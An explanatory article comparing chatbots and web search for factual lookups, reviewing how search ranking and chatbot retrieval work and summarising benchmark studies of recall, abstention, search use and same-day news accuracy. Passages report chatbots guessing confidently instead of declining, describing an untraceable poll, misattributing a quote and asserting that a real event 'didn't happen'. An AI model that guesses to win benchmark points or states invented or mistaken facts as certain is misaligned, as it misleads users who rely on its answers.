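# Can chatbots replace web search for factual questions?

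## How search engines and chatbots answer a factual question

A search engine keeps an index of web pages and returns a ranked list of links for a query, often with panels of stored data such as a map or a date. A chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, uses a large language model to answer in conversation. People ask both many of the same questions, such as the year of a battle, the name of a half-remembered film or whether a shop is open on Sunday. Search engines had been the usual place to look up such facts for roughly 25 years when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within weeks, The New York Times described it as a "code red" for Google.

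The two tools reach an answer by different routes, and much of what each gets right or wrong follows from the route. An easy query is enough to show them both: "When was the Eiffel Tower finished?" (The answer is March 1889.)

### Through a search engine

A search engine does most of its work before anyone asks a question. Google's guide to how its search works describes three stages. In the first, crawling, automated programs follow links from known pages to new ones and download the text, images and video they find. In the second, indexing, Google's software analyses each page, groups pages with near-identical content, picks the most representative page from each group, and may store the result in the index, a large database spread over thousands of computers. Many pages are never indexed because the site owner blocks crawlers, the page requires a login, or Google judges the page to be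 of low quality.

The third stage starts when someone types a query. The engine finds matching pages in the index and orders them by hundreds of factors, including the user's location, language and device. A search for "bicycle repair shops", Google's own example, returns different results in Paris and Hong Kong, though location hardly matters for a question about the age of a monument.

So many pages mention the Eiffel Tower that matching words alone is not enough to rank them well. *A taxonomy of web search*, a 2002 paper by Andrei Broder that grew out of work at the early search engine AltaVista, describes how ranking changed. Up to about 1997, engines ranked pages mostly by what was on the page. From 1998 they also considered which other pages linked to it, what words those links contained, and which results people clicked. If thousands of sites link to the tower's official website with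 the words "Eiffel Tower", that website moves up in the results. Broder also expected a third generation of engines to blend in data from other sources, so that a search for San Francisco might bring up a map, the weather and a hotel booking page. Modern results pages do this with panels. For the Eiffel Tower query, the date often appears in a box above the links.

When a crawler revisits a page that has changed, Google can update that page's record in its index and leave the rest alone. Apart from the box, the search engine provides a list of documents, each with its publisher's name, and the reader has to find the date in one of them.

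### Through a chatbot

A large language model contains no such list of documents. Developers train it on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. In that text, "Eiffel Tower" and "completed" often appear near "1889", so the model will answer 1889 when asked for the year. Model memory is what a model can state from training alone.

Answering from memory works well for a famous date, but when the training text was thin or contradictory, the model still produces an answer that can read just as smoothly. A model whose training data stops in the spring also has no record of what happened in the autumn. And an answer from memory comes with no source document for the reader to open.

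Web retrieval, in which a chatbot runs a web search, reads pages and bases its answer on them, deals with some of this. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a page of documentation for software developers, explains that Claude searches when a request depends on current or changeable information, such as news, prices, scores or company details that may have changed. It answers directly when the request draws on stable knowledge, including established facts. A question about the Eiffel Tower falls into the second group, so Claude may well answer it without searching unless the user asks for a search.

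In Anthropic's worked example, the question is when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born. The model writes that it will search, then issues the query "claude shannon birth date". Each result includes an address, a title and an indication of when the page last changed. The model then answers (30 April 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan) and cites Wikipedia, with up to 150 characters of the passage it relied on. A single fact usually takes one to three searches, while comparing several things can take ten or more.

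According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT rewrites the user's question into one or more targeted queries, which it sometimes sends to outside search companies. After reviewing the results, it may send narrower queries. For "good restaurants near me", it can estimate the user's city from their internet address and add the city's name to the query. A chatbot that retrieves web pages this way relies on search engines. It can draw on the recent pages they find, but if the right page is missing from the results, it has to answer without it. OpenAI advises readers to open the cited source and check that it supports the answer, because results and citations can be incomplete, out of date or wrong.

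### Language models inside the search engine

Search companies have meanwhile started to provide written answers as well as links. An AI summary is a written answer that a search engine places above its links. Google's version, called AI Overviews, appears for only some queries. AI Mode, which Google introduced in March 2025, replaces the list of links with a written answer and lets users ask follow-up questions.

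According to Google's advice to website owners, its AI search features rely on its ordinary ranking systems to fetch relevant pages from the search index, and the model writes its response from those pages and links to them. The model also generates a batch of related queries and runs them at the same time, a technique Google calls query fan-out. For someone asking how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the batch might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". PPC Land's *Explaining AI Mode* (2026), a trade-press guide, reports that Nick Fox, the Google executive in charge of search, has put the number of these queries at tens, hundreds or even thousands for a single request. The guide also reports a dispute over where AI Mode gets its pages. Experiments by the marketing agency DEJAN suggested that it uses a faster, rougher retrieval system than the one behind ordinary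 results, which Google has not confirmed. If DEJAN is right, an AI Mode answer and the list of links for the same query could be based on different pages.

The boundary between search engines and chatbots keeps moving. In May 2026 Google redesigned its search box to take longer questions and announced in *A new era for AI Search* that users could ask a follow-up from an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode. Liz Reid, who runs search at Google, described the aim as bringing "the best of web and the best of AI together" (Michigan Public, 2026). On 12 November Google made Gemini 4 Hydrogen the default model in AI Mode and began using it for the hardest AI Overview questions (Southern, 2026, *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*). Including the earlier changes listed in PPC Land's guide, Google has changed the default model at least four times in twenty months. On 13 November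 Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Testing Dropping AI Mode Again* that Google was trying out results pages without the AI Mode tab or the follow-up box.

Comparing chatbots with search therefore partly means comparing two mixtures of retrieved facts and model-written text. Google may answer the Eiffel Tower query with a sentence written by a language model, and ChatGPT may answer it with a fact taken from a search result. They still differ in the proportions of the mixture, the data each company holds, and what the reader sees first. The complaint "Google got it wrong" is ambiguous because the error may be in a linked page, a stored panel or the model's text. A test result from a year ago may also describe a model that Google has since replaced.

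### What people want from a search

The Eiffel Tower query asks for a fact, but a lot of searching does not. Broder's paper is still the standard source for this point. He sorted queries by what the user is trying to do:

- **Navigational:** the user wants to reach a particular site. Someone who types "Greyhound Bus" probably wants the bus company's home page, and there is usually one right result.
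- **Informational:** the user wants to read something that is already on one or more web pages. Broder's examples run from the very broad ("cars") to the narrow ("Scoville heat units").
- **Transactional:** the user wants to do something on a site, such as buy a product, download a song or consult a database.

Broder estimated the shares of navigational, informational and transactional searches in two ways. A 2001 pop-up survey of AltaVista users drew 3,190 usable replies, from about a tenth of those who saw it. From these he estimated shares of about 25%, 39% and 36%, respectively. He also manually classified 400 queries from AltaVista's logs, which gave 20%, 48% and 30%. He called the log figures "soft" because it is hard to infer what someone meant by two or three words. The survey is also imperfect, since people who answer pop-ups are not a random sample, and both sets of figures are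 about 25 years old. But both methods put informational queries below half, which weakens any claim that a tool that writes good answers can replace search as a whole.

Broder's categories do not fully match the everyday idea of a factual question. Broder classed lookups in Yellow Pages-type directories as transactional because the user is going to a database, yet a person who wants a plumber's phone number would surely say they were looking up a fact. Much of the disagreement about chatbots concerns this kind of query, where the fact is simple but is stored in a record that somebody has to keep current.

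*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) applies the same distinction to chatbots. An answer can replace a search when the user wants a calculation, a piece of writing or some product information, but not when the user wants a particular video or a discussion that exists only on one site. Similarly, a paragraph about Greyhound is little use to someone who wants the Greyhound site. In December 2026, *Google AI Mode Navigational Site Feature* (Schwartz, 2026) described a new card in AI Mode for such navigational queries. The card looks like the top result of an ordinary search and sometimes appears without a written answer.

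### The case for answers and the case for links

Chatbots are appealing because they accept a whole question and reply to it directly. Chirag Shah, who studies search systems at the University of Washington, pointed out in 2023 that before search engines, people asked librarians and other experts, who talked with them and tailored the reply. He wrote in Freethink's *A search engine researcher explains the promise and peril* that typing keywords and getting back a list "ranked by some unknown function is not ideal". When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's search feature in the autumn of 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he found it "way faster/easier" for many queries and expected the gain to be largest for complex research (Fortune, 2024). Some queries are also hard to express in keywords. One early user, an author, hoped ChatGPT could identify a British comedy about Orthodox Jews from the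 early 2000s, which he could describe but not name.

That author was a friend of Gary Marcus, a scientist and persistent critic of language models. In *Is ChatGPT Really a “Code Red” for Google Search?*, published at the end of December 2022, Marcus reported that ChatGPT had given his friend nothing usable. Marcus then tried YouChat, a chatbot built for search. It suggested *A Mighty Wind*, which is neither British nor about Orthodox Jews, though it gave the correct director and year. When Marcus asked for an opinion poll his friend half remembered, YouChat described one he could not trace, and the figures changed when he asked again. Perplexity, another early hybrid of search and language model, gave a real reference, but to a study mainly about religion. Marcus found the right poll himself, halfway down an ordinary page of links.

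He explained that language models "are not databases". A search engine stores records that it can change one by one, while a language model stores relationships between bits of text and recombines them, and it can join bits that do not belong together. Correcting or updating a language model typically meant retraining it over weeks or months. That December, for example, ChatGPT could not identify Twitter's owner.

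The argument's point about updating is now much weaker, because a chatbot with web retrieval can read today's pages without retraining. Retrieval does not so easily fix the problem of joining the wrong things together. In Marcus's best example, which involved a real linked article, a chatbot from the search company Neeva credited him with a prediction about jobs that another speaker at the same conference had made. That was a 2022 model, and how often current models make the same mistake has to be measured rather than inferred from how they work.

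Shah warned that if a system is wrong 10% of the time, "you don't know which 10%", and users may lack the skill or motivation to find out. Chatbots now cite sources, which helps but does not fully solve the problem. Maarten de Rijke, a search researcher at the University of Amsterdam, said in *In Search of Better Search*, an article in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, that models often write the answer first and look for evidence afterwards, so a real source can end up attached to a claim that did not come from it.

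Many people now hold a middle position that emerged from these exchanges. They accept that the two tools overlap widely, but they still see two advantages for search. Search engines have fresh data on places, opening hours and businesses, and a chatbot's answers are hard to check. The first advantage is less secure than it sounds, because Google feeds its business listings into its AI answers and ChatGPT may get nearby listings from outside providers. It therefore depends on which product has access to which records. The magazine article makes a stronger, testable claim that search engines are better for specific facts in general, which would include facts about the Eiffel Tower.

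### Three meanings of "replace"

People who argue about whether chatbots can replace search often mean different things. Some mean only that a chatbot can do the job, which can be shown by a successful trial or a description of what the product can access. For example, OpenAI's help page lists restaurant tables from OpenTable, Resy and Yelp, so ChatGPT can find a free table on some plans and for some restaurants. But one success doesn't show how often a chatbot will fail.

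Others mean that a chatbot does the job as reliably as a search engine. A few good or bad examples prove very little about this. Testing it requires putting a large set of questions with known answers to both tools at about the same time, counting the errors, and noting whether a user could have spotted them. Such tests are hard to run fairly because a chatbot's sentence can be marked right or wrong as it stands, while a list of ten links can't be marked until somebody chooses one and reads it. A fair comparison has to include that person, or at least specify which link or panel counts as the search engine's answer.

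The last meaning of "replace" is that people have switched. Browsing records, surveys and the companies' own counts provide evidence on this, but each is incomplete. For instance, Shi and colleagues followed the desktop browsing of 45,386 American households and found that conventional searches fell in the months after a household took up ChatGPT, but their records could not show what anyone had asked. Switching also doesn't prove that the new tool is as good as the old one. Google's Nick Fox told the news site Semafor that he was surprised by how slow and inaccurate ChatGPT was during its early success, and by the fact that people embraced it anyway (Smith, 2026, *Google’s Nick Fox on remaking its search engine*).

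## Looking up a fact that does not change

The answer to the Eiffel Tower question will be the same next year, so a model trained last spring can't be out of date about it. This removes one of the oldest complaints about chatbots. But the model may still give a wrong answer if it can't recall the fact.

### Common facts and rare ones

The usual explanation for a chatbot's trouble with obscure facts, that the model never learned them, is still largely true of small models. A fact that appears on thousands of training pages leaves a strong trace in the model, while a fact that appears on two leaves a faint one or none. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found that the smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 had failed to store 85% of the facts tested, and the largest version 23%. The big commercial models had a different problem.

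The test checked each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in two ways. The researchers tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and having it complete the sentence or answer a question about it. They then tested whether the model could recall the fact by asking four ordinary questions without the passage, two in each direction. For example, if the fact is that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, a question can ask where Oasis played its first gig or which band played its first gig there. A model passed only if it got all four questions right in most of its attempts.

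The frontier models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26–34% of them when they had to answer straight away. When they could first "think" by writing out intermediate text, they failed to recall 11–12%. The four-question rule is strict, so a user who asks one question will see fewer failures. But most of the failures involved facts that the model had stored.

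Rarity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. Without thinking, it could recall 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored but only 63.3% of the rare ones. The direction of the question also affected recall. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when it reversed that order. The reversed questions were no harder than the others in multiple-choice form, so the models could recognise an answer that they could not produce. Thinking helped most where recall was worst, raising Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones.

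"Rare" facts here are those from little-read encyclopedia articles. Many facts that people look up, such as the architect of a village hall, have no encyclopedia article. The older explanation, that the model never stored the fact, may well still hold for these, and if it does, more reasoning will not recover them.

### Guessing and declining

When a model can't recall a fact, such as the name of a band, it can write "I don't know" or guess a plausible name. Training tends to favour guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, argues that most benchmarks reward guessing over abstaining and that this reinforces overconfidence in the later stages of training.

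Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of naming the right band. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, a guess scores 0.2 points on average and declining to answer scores zero, so guessing is always the better choice. If the test also takes away a point for each wrong answer, the same guess loses 0.6 points on average, and guessing is better than declining only when the chance of being right is above one half.

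Three measures help separate a model's knowledge from its caution. Accuracy over all questions is the share of all questions that the model gets right. Accuracy over attempted questions is the share it gets right among those it doesn't decline. The abstention rate is the share of all questions it declines. Suppose two models are given the same 100 questions. The first answers all of them and gets 60 right. The second declines 30 and gets 54 of the other 70 right.

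| | Bold model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 54 |
| Wrong | 40 | 16 |
| Declined | 0 | 30 |
| Accuracy over all questions | 60% | 54% |
| Accuracy over attempted questions | 60% | 77% |
| Right minus wrong | 20 | 38 |

A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy over all questions puts the bold model first. Someone who plans to use the answers without checking them would probably prefer the cautious model. It gives six fewer right answers but 24 fewer wrong ones, and the user can search the web for the 30 questions it declined to answer.

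Real models show the same trade-off. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of factual tests from Google, reports that OpenAI's o3 got 57.0% of the memory questions right and GPT-5 got 55.7%. But o3 declined only 1.9% of the questions while GPT-5 declined 13.3%, so GPT-5 was more accurate on the questions it attempted, at 64.3% to 58.2%. Newer models are not always more cautious. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines questions it must answer from memory less often than Mythos 5 does, and so gets more right and more wrong, for a slightly lower net score.

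How often a model declines to answer also depends on how the question is asked. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cleaned up an earlier OpenAI test to make *SimpleQA Verified*, a set of 1,000 short factual questions that models answer without tools. When the research group Epoch AI gave models only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%, according to the group's *SimpleQA Verified* page. In August 2026 Epoch AI began adding a line that calls the exercise "a guessing game, not a test". Across the models it ran again, the average abstention rate fell from 15% to under 1%. A user who asks a chatbot for its best guess should therefore expect to get one, even when the model has little basis for it.

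### When a chatbot searches

Most chatbots can also look up the fact, though Anthropic tells developers that Claude answers questions about established facts without searching. Outsiders can't inspect what determines whether a commercial model searches, but they can count how often it does.

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested two OpenAI and two Anthropic models, and its current version reports tests from August 2026. The main set has 783 questions about facts that were settled before the models' training data ended, such as who was president of Mozambique in 1996. Each model answered every question twice, once with web search off and once with it on. With search on, the model could search up to twice, but the instructions did not encourage it to.

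| Model | Right, search off | Right, search on | Questions searched | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 607 | 246 | 26 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 681 | 295 | 33 |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 655 | 309 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 602 | 262 | 28 |

The models searched on 77–87% of the questions, although in principle they could have answered all of them from memory. That is a lot more searching than Anthropic's description would suggest. It was also worth doing. Haiku's searches corrected about nine wrong answers for every right one they spoiled. (In another 143 cases Haiku searched and was wrong both before and after.)

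Kale's counts agree with the accuracy scores for Haiku, but not for GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.6. By these counts, GPT-5 was right without search on 237 of the questions it later searched. Even if it was also right on the 128 questions it did not search, that makes 365 out of 783, or 47%, far below the reported 75.5%. One set of figures must be wrong. Accuracy rose for every model, so there is little doubt that search helped, but the number of corrections for the two larger models may be inflated.

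The models were fairly good at deciding when not to search. They were right 79–94% of the time when they answered without searching, compared with 78–86% after one search and 35–71% after two. Accuracy probably fell because the models searched twice on hard questions, where the first search had not found an answer. Kale reads the pattern partly as a sign that unnecessary searching does harm, which seems less likely.

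Two annotators also reviewed a sample of the failed searches. Poor search queries caused 50–60% of the failures on the 783 older questions. For example, when asked who ran the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016, one model searched for "OKF CEO" and came back with a more recent chief executive. Most of the other failures came from the sources. For the Mozambique question, a model relied on a 1975 newspaper article and named the country's first president, Samora Machel, when the right answer was Joaquim Chissano. In only 11–17% of the failures, the model found the right information but misreported it. A search can therefore give the wrong answer even for a fact that never changes, because the web also holds the answers for other years.

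Kale also had the models rate their confidence from 0 to 1. With search off, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 8–14 percentage points. With search on, it grew to 17–27 points because the models became overconfident. A chatbot that has searched is more likely to be right, but its stated confidence is less reliable.

The second set has 288 questions whose answers changed after training ended, most of them about who currently holds some post. The models searched on 87.5–93.9% of these and got 61–71% right. Without a search, they got none right. Kale then fetched the top two Google results for each question and had the same model answer from a summary of them. This cruder method scored 85–91%, which suggests that the models could have searched better. However, the two set-ups differ in several ways, so this is not a clean test of Google against the models' own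 search tools.

### Scores from memory and with search

The FACTS tests cover both routes with harder questions. For the memory part, Cheng and colleagues started from questions that many users had shown interest in, picked the less common topics, and kept only questions with an answer in Wikipedia. They then removed every question that any of five freely downloadable models could answer. The remaining 2,104 questions include who played harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files* (Tommy Morgan) and what the boiling point of triphosgene is.

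The search part has 1,884 questions, most of which require several steps. One question is which film written by the creator of *The Sopranos* came out first (*Grave of the Vampire*). Every model used the same search engine, Brave, so that differences in score would reflect how well the model searched. Three people checked each answer, and the team removed any question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching.

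In the results published in December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led both parts, with 76.4% from memory and 83.8% with search. A model that does poorly from memory can still do well with search. Claude 4.5 Opus scored only 30.6% from memory but 73.2% with search, and on the search questions it attempted, it was slightly more accurate than Gemini 3 Pro, 88.2% to 87.6%. The two parts contain different questions, so the gap between them does not measure how much searching helps. The makers chose the questions because other models had failed on them, so the scores do not show how often chatbots make mistakes in everyday use.

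Scores have risen quickly. In March 2026, the newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest* (The Aggregate Digest, 2026) listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the leader on both parts, with 78.9% from memory and 85.6% with search. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that scores on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

The best recent figures come from the AA-Omniscience benchmark, which covers business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Its main score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which penalises wrong guesses. At its launch, even the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy. On the harder version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% right and a net score of 67.

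Those two numbers imply that Fable 5.2 was wrong on about 12% of the questions and declined, or only partly answered, about 9%. So when it did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more often than not. Gemini 4 Carbon did best on this measure, giving a wrong answer in only 4% of such cases. But LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, comes third with 8%. A model can do well on this measure by declining nearly everything, so the figure is of little use without the model's accuracy.

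### The same questions put to both tools

None of those tests scores a search engine as a person would use it, which requires a rule for turning a page of links into an answer. Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada (2024), in *Search Engines, Large Language Models or Both?*, proposed a rule that later researchers have reused. They put yes-or-no health questions, such as whether ankle braces help to heal tendonitis, to Google, Bing, Yahoo! and DuckDuckGo. A program extracted the most relevant passage from each result, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, classified the passage as yes, no or neither. They then simulated two kinds of reader. The "lazy" reader goes down the list and accepts the first yes or no, while the "diligent" reader collects three such answers and goes with the majority. An answer counted as correct if it matched the medical consensus.

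The search engines were less accurate than the language models by this method. However, the models' answers depended heavily on how the researchers worded the request, and some were badly wrong. Giving the models search results to read worked very well, even for the smallest models. Lower-ranked search results were no less accurate than those at the top. The models in that study are long out of date, and so is any ranking based on them. Ren and Sun (2026), in *Comparing large language models and search engine responses to common orthodontic questions*, also found that language models did better. Experts gave the models' answers to 45 questions a median quality rating of 4.0, against 3.5 for search engines. But Ren and Sun collected the answers in December 2024, and the ratings measured overall quality rather than the number of errors.

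The largest comparison is less favourable to chatbots. In *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) took 12,165 yes-or-no questions from Chinese search logs, more than half of them about health. Between January and March 2026 they put these to three search engines, the same engines' AI summaries, and three language models without web search. The search-engine figures below assume a reader who looks through at most ten results.

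| System | Right when it gave a clear answer | No clear answer | Right over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu search | 75.2% | 4.5% | 71.8% |
| Bing China search | 74.5% | 7.8% | 68.7% |
| Sogou search | 74.1% | 16.8% | 61.6% |
| Bing AI summary | 74.3% | 17.5% | 61.3% |
| Baidu AI summary | 73.8% | 20.9% | 58.4% |
| Sogou AI summary | 74.2% | 24.1% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.2% | 24.4% | 55.3% |
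| GLM-4-Plus | 73.6% | 34.9% | 47.9% |
| Qwen-Max | 78.9% | 57.3% | 33.7% |

The first column shows that the systems were about equally reliable when they gave a definite answer. The search engines lead in the last column because they gave definite answers more often. The set-up explains part of that lead, since the language models had one attempt each and an explicit "uncertain" option, while the imaginary reader could skip a vague page and try the next. Qwen-Max, which ranks highest in the first column and lowest in the last, is an extreme case of the cautious model in the worked example.

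None of the systems did very well. The true answer was yes for 69% of the questions, so always answering yes would have scored 69%. When the true answer was no, the lazy reader of a results page was right only 32–45% of the time, which is worse than chance. Reading three answers instead of one made little difference. On these questions, the AI summaries stayed below 60% and the language models below 65%. Liu and colleagues suggest that web pages support a claim more readily than they contradict one, and that language models tend to give answers that fit the way a question is framed.

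The exact figures warrant some caution. DeepSeek-R1 produced the reference answers from one passage per question, and it was also one of the models tested and one of the three judges that classified the web results. Human annotators who checked a sample of the judges' labels agreed with 80% of those for search results and 86% of those for AI summaries. The study also tested the language models without web access, which is not how most people now use them. It gives decent evidence that a results page is better than those three models' memory for Chinese yes-or-no questions, mainly because it more often yields some answer. It does not support the broader claim that search engines are better at specific facts than a chatbot that can search.

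### When memory is enough

A chatbot's memory is good enough for a fixed fact that a great many pages state, such as a capital city, the dates of a major war or who wrote a well-known novel, provided that a mistake would do little harm. The question should also run in the same direction as people usually write the fact. "Where did Oasis play its first gig?" is safer than "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?" A thinking mode, if the chatbot has one, is worth using for anything obscure, even when the question involves no reasoning.

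The clearest warning sign is an obscure subject. If the subject would have a short, little-read Wikipedia article, or none, the user should ask the chatbot to search the web or use a search engine instead. The same goes for exact figures about minor subjects, such as a boiling point, since a wrong figure looks just like a right one. Another warning sign is an answer that changes when the user asks again in a new conversation, although a model can also repeat the same mistake.

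When a question gives a detail and asks for the name that fits it, the user can check the answer by asking the reverse question in a new conversation. For example, if the chatbot names Oasis as the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk, the user can ask where Oasis played its first gig. This is better than asking "Was it Oasis?", because models do worse on questions where the right answer is no.

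If the chatbot has searched, a reader can check what period its source covers. A question about who worked at an organisation in 2016 needs a source that covers 2016, because the organisation's current page may list only the people who work there now.

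## Asking about recent events

Unlike the year the Eiffel Tower was finished, this morning's news can't be in a model's memory. A chatbot's answer about it depends on four steps:

1. The chatbot treats its memory as out of date and decides to search.
2. The search finds reports of the event.
3. The chatbot picks the right report, covering the right people, place and date.
4. It takes the right detail from that report.

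With a search engine, the first step can't fail, and the reader does the last two steps. Readers make mistakes in those steps too, but they can see the headline, publisher and date of whatever they open.

### Noticing that memory is out of date

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Shortly before 9 am Eastern time, the magazine WIRED asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the AI search service Perplexity, about the capture. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen", according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. Perplexity replied that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and that any sensational claims probably came from misinformation. Claude and Gemini did not make this mistake, according to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*.

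WIRED blamed ChatGPT's wrong answer on its training data, which for that version ended in September 2024. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center disagreed in the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026). They asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the first answer was probably wrong because ChatGPT didn't search. A Perplexity spokesperson told WIRED that its own system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which can lead it to use less computing power on the answer.

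One question asked on one morning can't show how often this happens. In Kale's tests, models ran a search for roughly nine in ten questions whose answers had changed since training, so this first step usually works. A shocking event may be harder than a routine change of office-holder, because what the model learned in training makes the event look unlikely.

A chatbot may give an outdated answer even when it searches the web. In late May 2025, European broadcasters asked several chatbots "Who is the Pope?" Pope Francis had died in April, but ChatGPT, Copilot (Microsoft's chatbot) and Gemini each named him as the current pope in at least one reply. Copilot's reply also gave the date of his death. The example comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), an audit that the BBC ran with the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters.

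### Same-day questions from the BBC

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of whether chatbots can find the right report. For 14 days in February 2026, the researchers collected the top 15 articles a day from each of six BBC News services: US & Canada (English), Afrique (French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Local journalists write for each service, so the articles are not translations of one another.

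Gemini 3 Flash turned the articles into 25 questions per service per day, or 2,100 in all. Each question asked for one specific detail, such as the host city of the second round of US-brokered peace talks between Ukraine and Russia, and had five possible answers. The wrong answers were close to the correct one, such as a figure for a slightly different group. Six models each answered every question using their own company's web search.

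| Model | All services | US & Canada | Hindi | Other four services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 96.6% | 90.0% | 94.9–98.0% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 86.0% | 95.7–98.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 96.0% | 88.0% | 90.9–97.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 95.7% | 82.0% | 90.6–92.6% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 75.4% | 85.7–87.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% | 68.3–74.3% |

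These are good scores for news that was only hours old. When an earlier test of this kind, RealTimeQA, began in 2022, the best systems that could search got about 60%, and by 2024 they had reached the low 80s. The differences between models are also large enough for a user to notice. Gemini 3 Flash made a mistake about once in 22 questions and GPT-5 about once in seven. (Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions, so its lead of less than a point over Grok 4 means very little.)

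The test conditions were easier than everyday use, though. Every question began with the date and every model had search switched on, which makes a Maduro-style failure much less likely. Suzgun and colleagues point out that search engines index the BBC well, so results for smaller outlets would probably be worse. On the other hand, the BBC restricts AI companies' crawlers, which puts the companies that comply at a disadvantage. Claude never cited the BBC and GPT-5 almost never did, so they had to find the same facts elsewhere.

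The biggest advantage was the list of options. The researchers asked one April day's questions both with and without options, and average accuracy fell from 86.9% with them to about 70–71% without them. Accuracy fell by 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, 13 for Grok 4, 15 for GPT-5 and 22 for GPT-4o mini. The ranking of the models stayed the same.

One of GPT-5's correct answers shows how multiple-choice options can help. The question asked for the rate of gun licences in British Columbia. GPT-5 found a count of 357,053 licences and a population figure from 2019, and calculated a rate of about 6.05 per 100 people, although dividing those numbers gives 6.96. It then chose the option nearest its own figure, 6,240 per 100,000, which was correct. Without the options, GPT-5 would presumably have given its own incorrect figure.

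### Where the answers went wrong

With web search switched off, accuracy on the US & Canada questions fell by 31–46 points, to between 51% and 61%. Grok 4's wrong answers rose from 0.8 to 12.2 a day, out of 25 questions. These scores are still well above the 20% expected from random guessing, because many news stories are new developments in situations already covered in the models' training data.

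Suzgun and colleagues then had three language models sort all 1,497 wrong answers into eight types. Grouped by step, the results are:

| What went wrong | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The search found nothing relevant enough | 38.8% |
| The chatbot used a related report with different details | 32.7% |
| It had the right information but overrode, misread or misapplied it | 19.3% |
| It had the right information but gave a malformed reply | 9.2% |

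The first two rows are retrieval failures and add up to 71.5%. The shares are approximate because all three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors, but retrieval failures are so far ahead that moderate mislabelling wouldn't change the conclusion. The errors in the last row would hardly matter to a person, who can read answers that a program can't.

The second row shows the kind of error that is hardest to spot. The chatbot reports a real source accurately, but the source is about something slightly different from the question. It might give a country's crude oil imports when the question was about all imports, or count the players in the men's cricket competition when the question covered the women's as well. The broadcasters' audit found similar mix-ups between dates. Copilot said that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. When asked who had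 won Portugal's legislative elections, it described the 2024 vote instead of the one held the month before the question was asked.

### The Hindi gap

All six models did worst in Hindi, where their average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% in the other five languages. Even without GPT-4o mini, the remaining five models got about 16% of Hindi questions wrong, compared with 5–8% in the other languages, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers.

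One question asked what share of the world's merchant mariners are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%. A model found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%. The researchers think this is typical: the search misses the Hindi article and returns an English page on the same subject, and the model answers from that page.

Without search, GPT-5 got roughly 60% of the Hindi questions right, about the same as in English, so it doesn't seem to have had trouble reading Hindi. But search added only 15 points in Hindi, compared with 31 in English.

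Reliance on English pages can't fully explain the models' lower accuracy in Hindi. English Wikipedia was the most-cited site for Hindi questions, ahead of every Hindi-language outlet, but it accounted for only 3.1% of citations. It also ranked in the top three for Arabic, Russian and Turkish, where accuracy was around 90%. BBC Hindi publishes more local, transport and education stories, which the models found harder in every language. The researchers also sent all the questions from servers in the United States, which may have pushed the search results towards English. They still consider poor indexing of Hindi pages the main cause. That seems plausible, but nobody outside the companies can inspect the search systems to confirm it.

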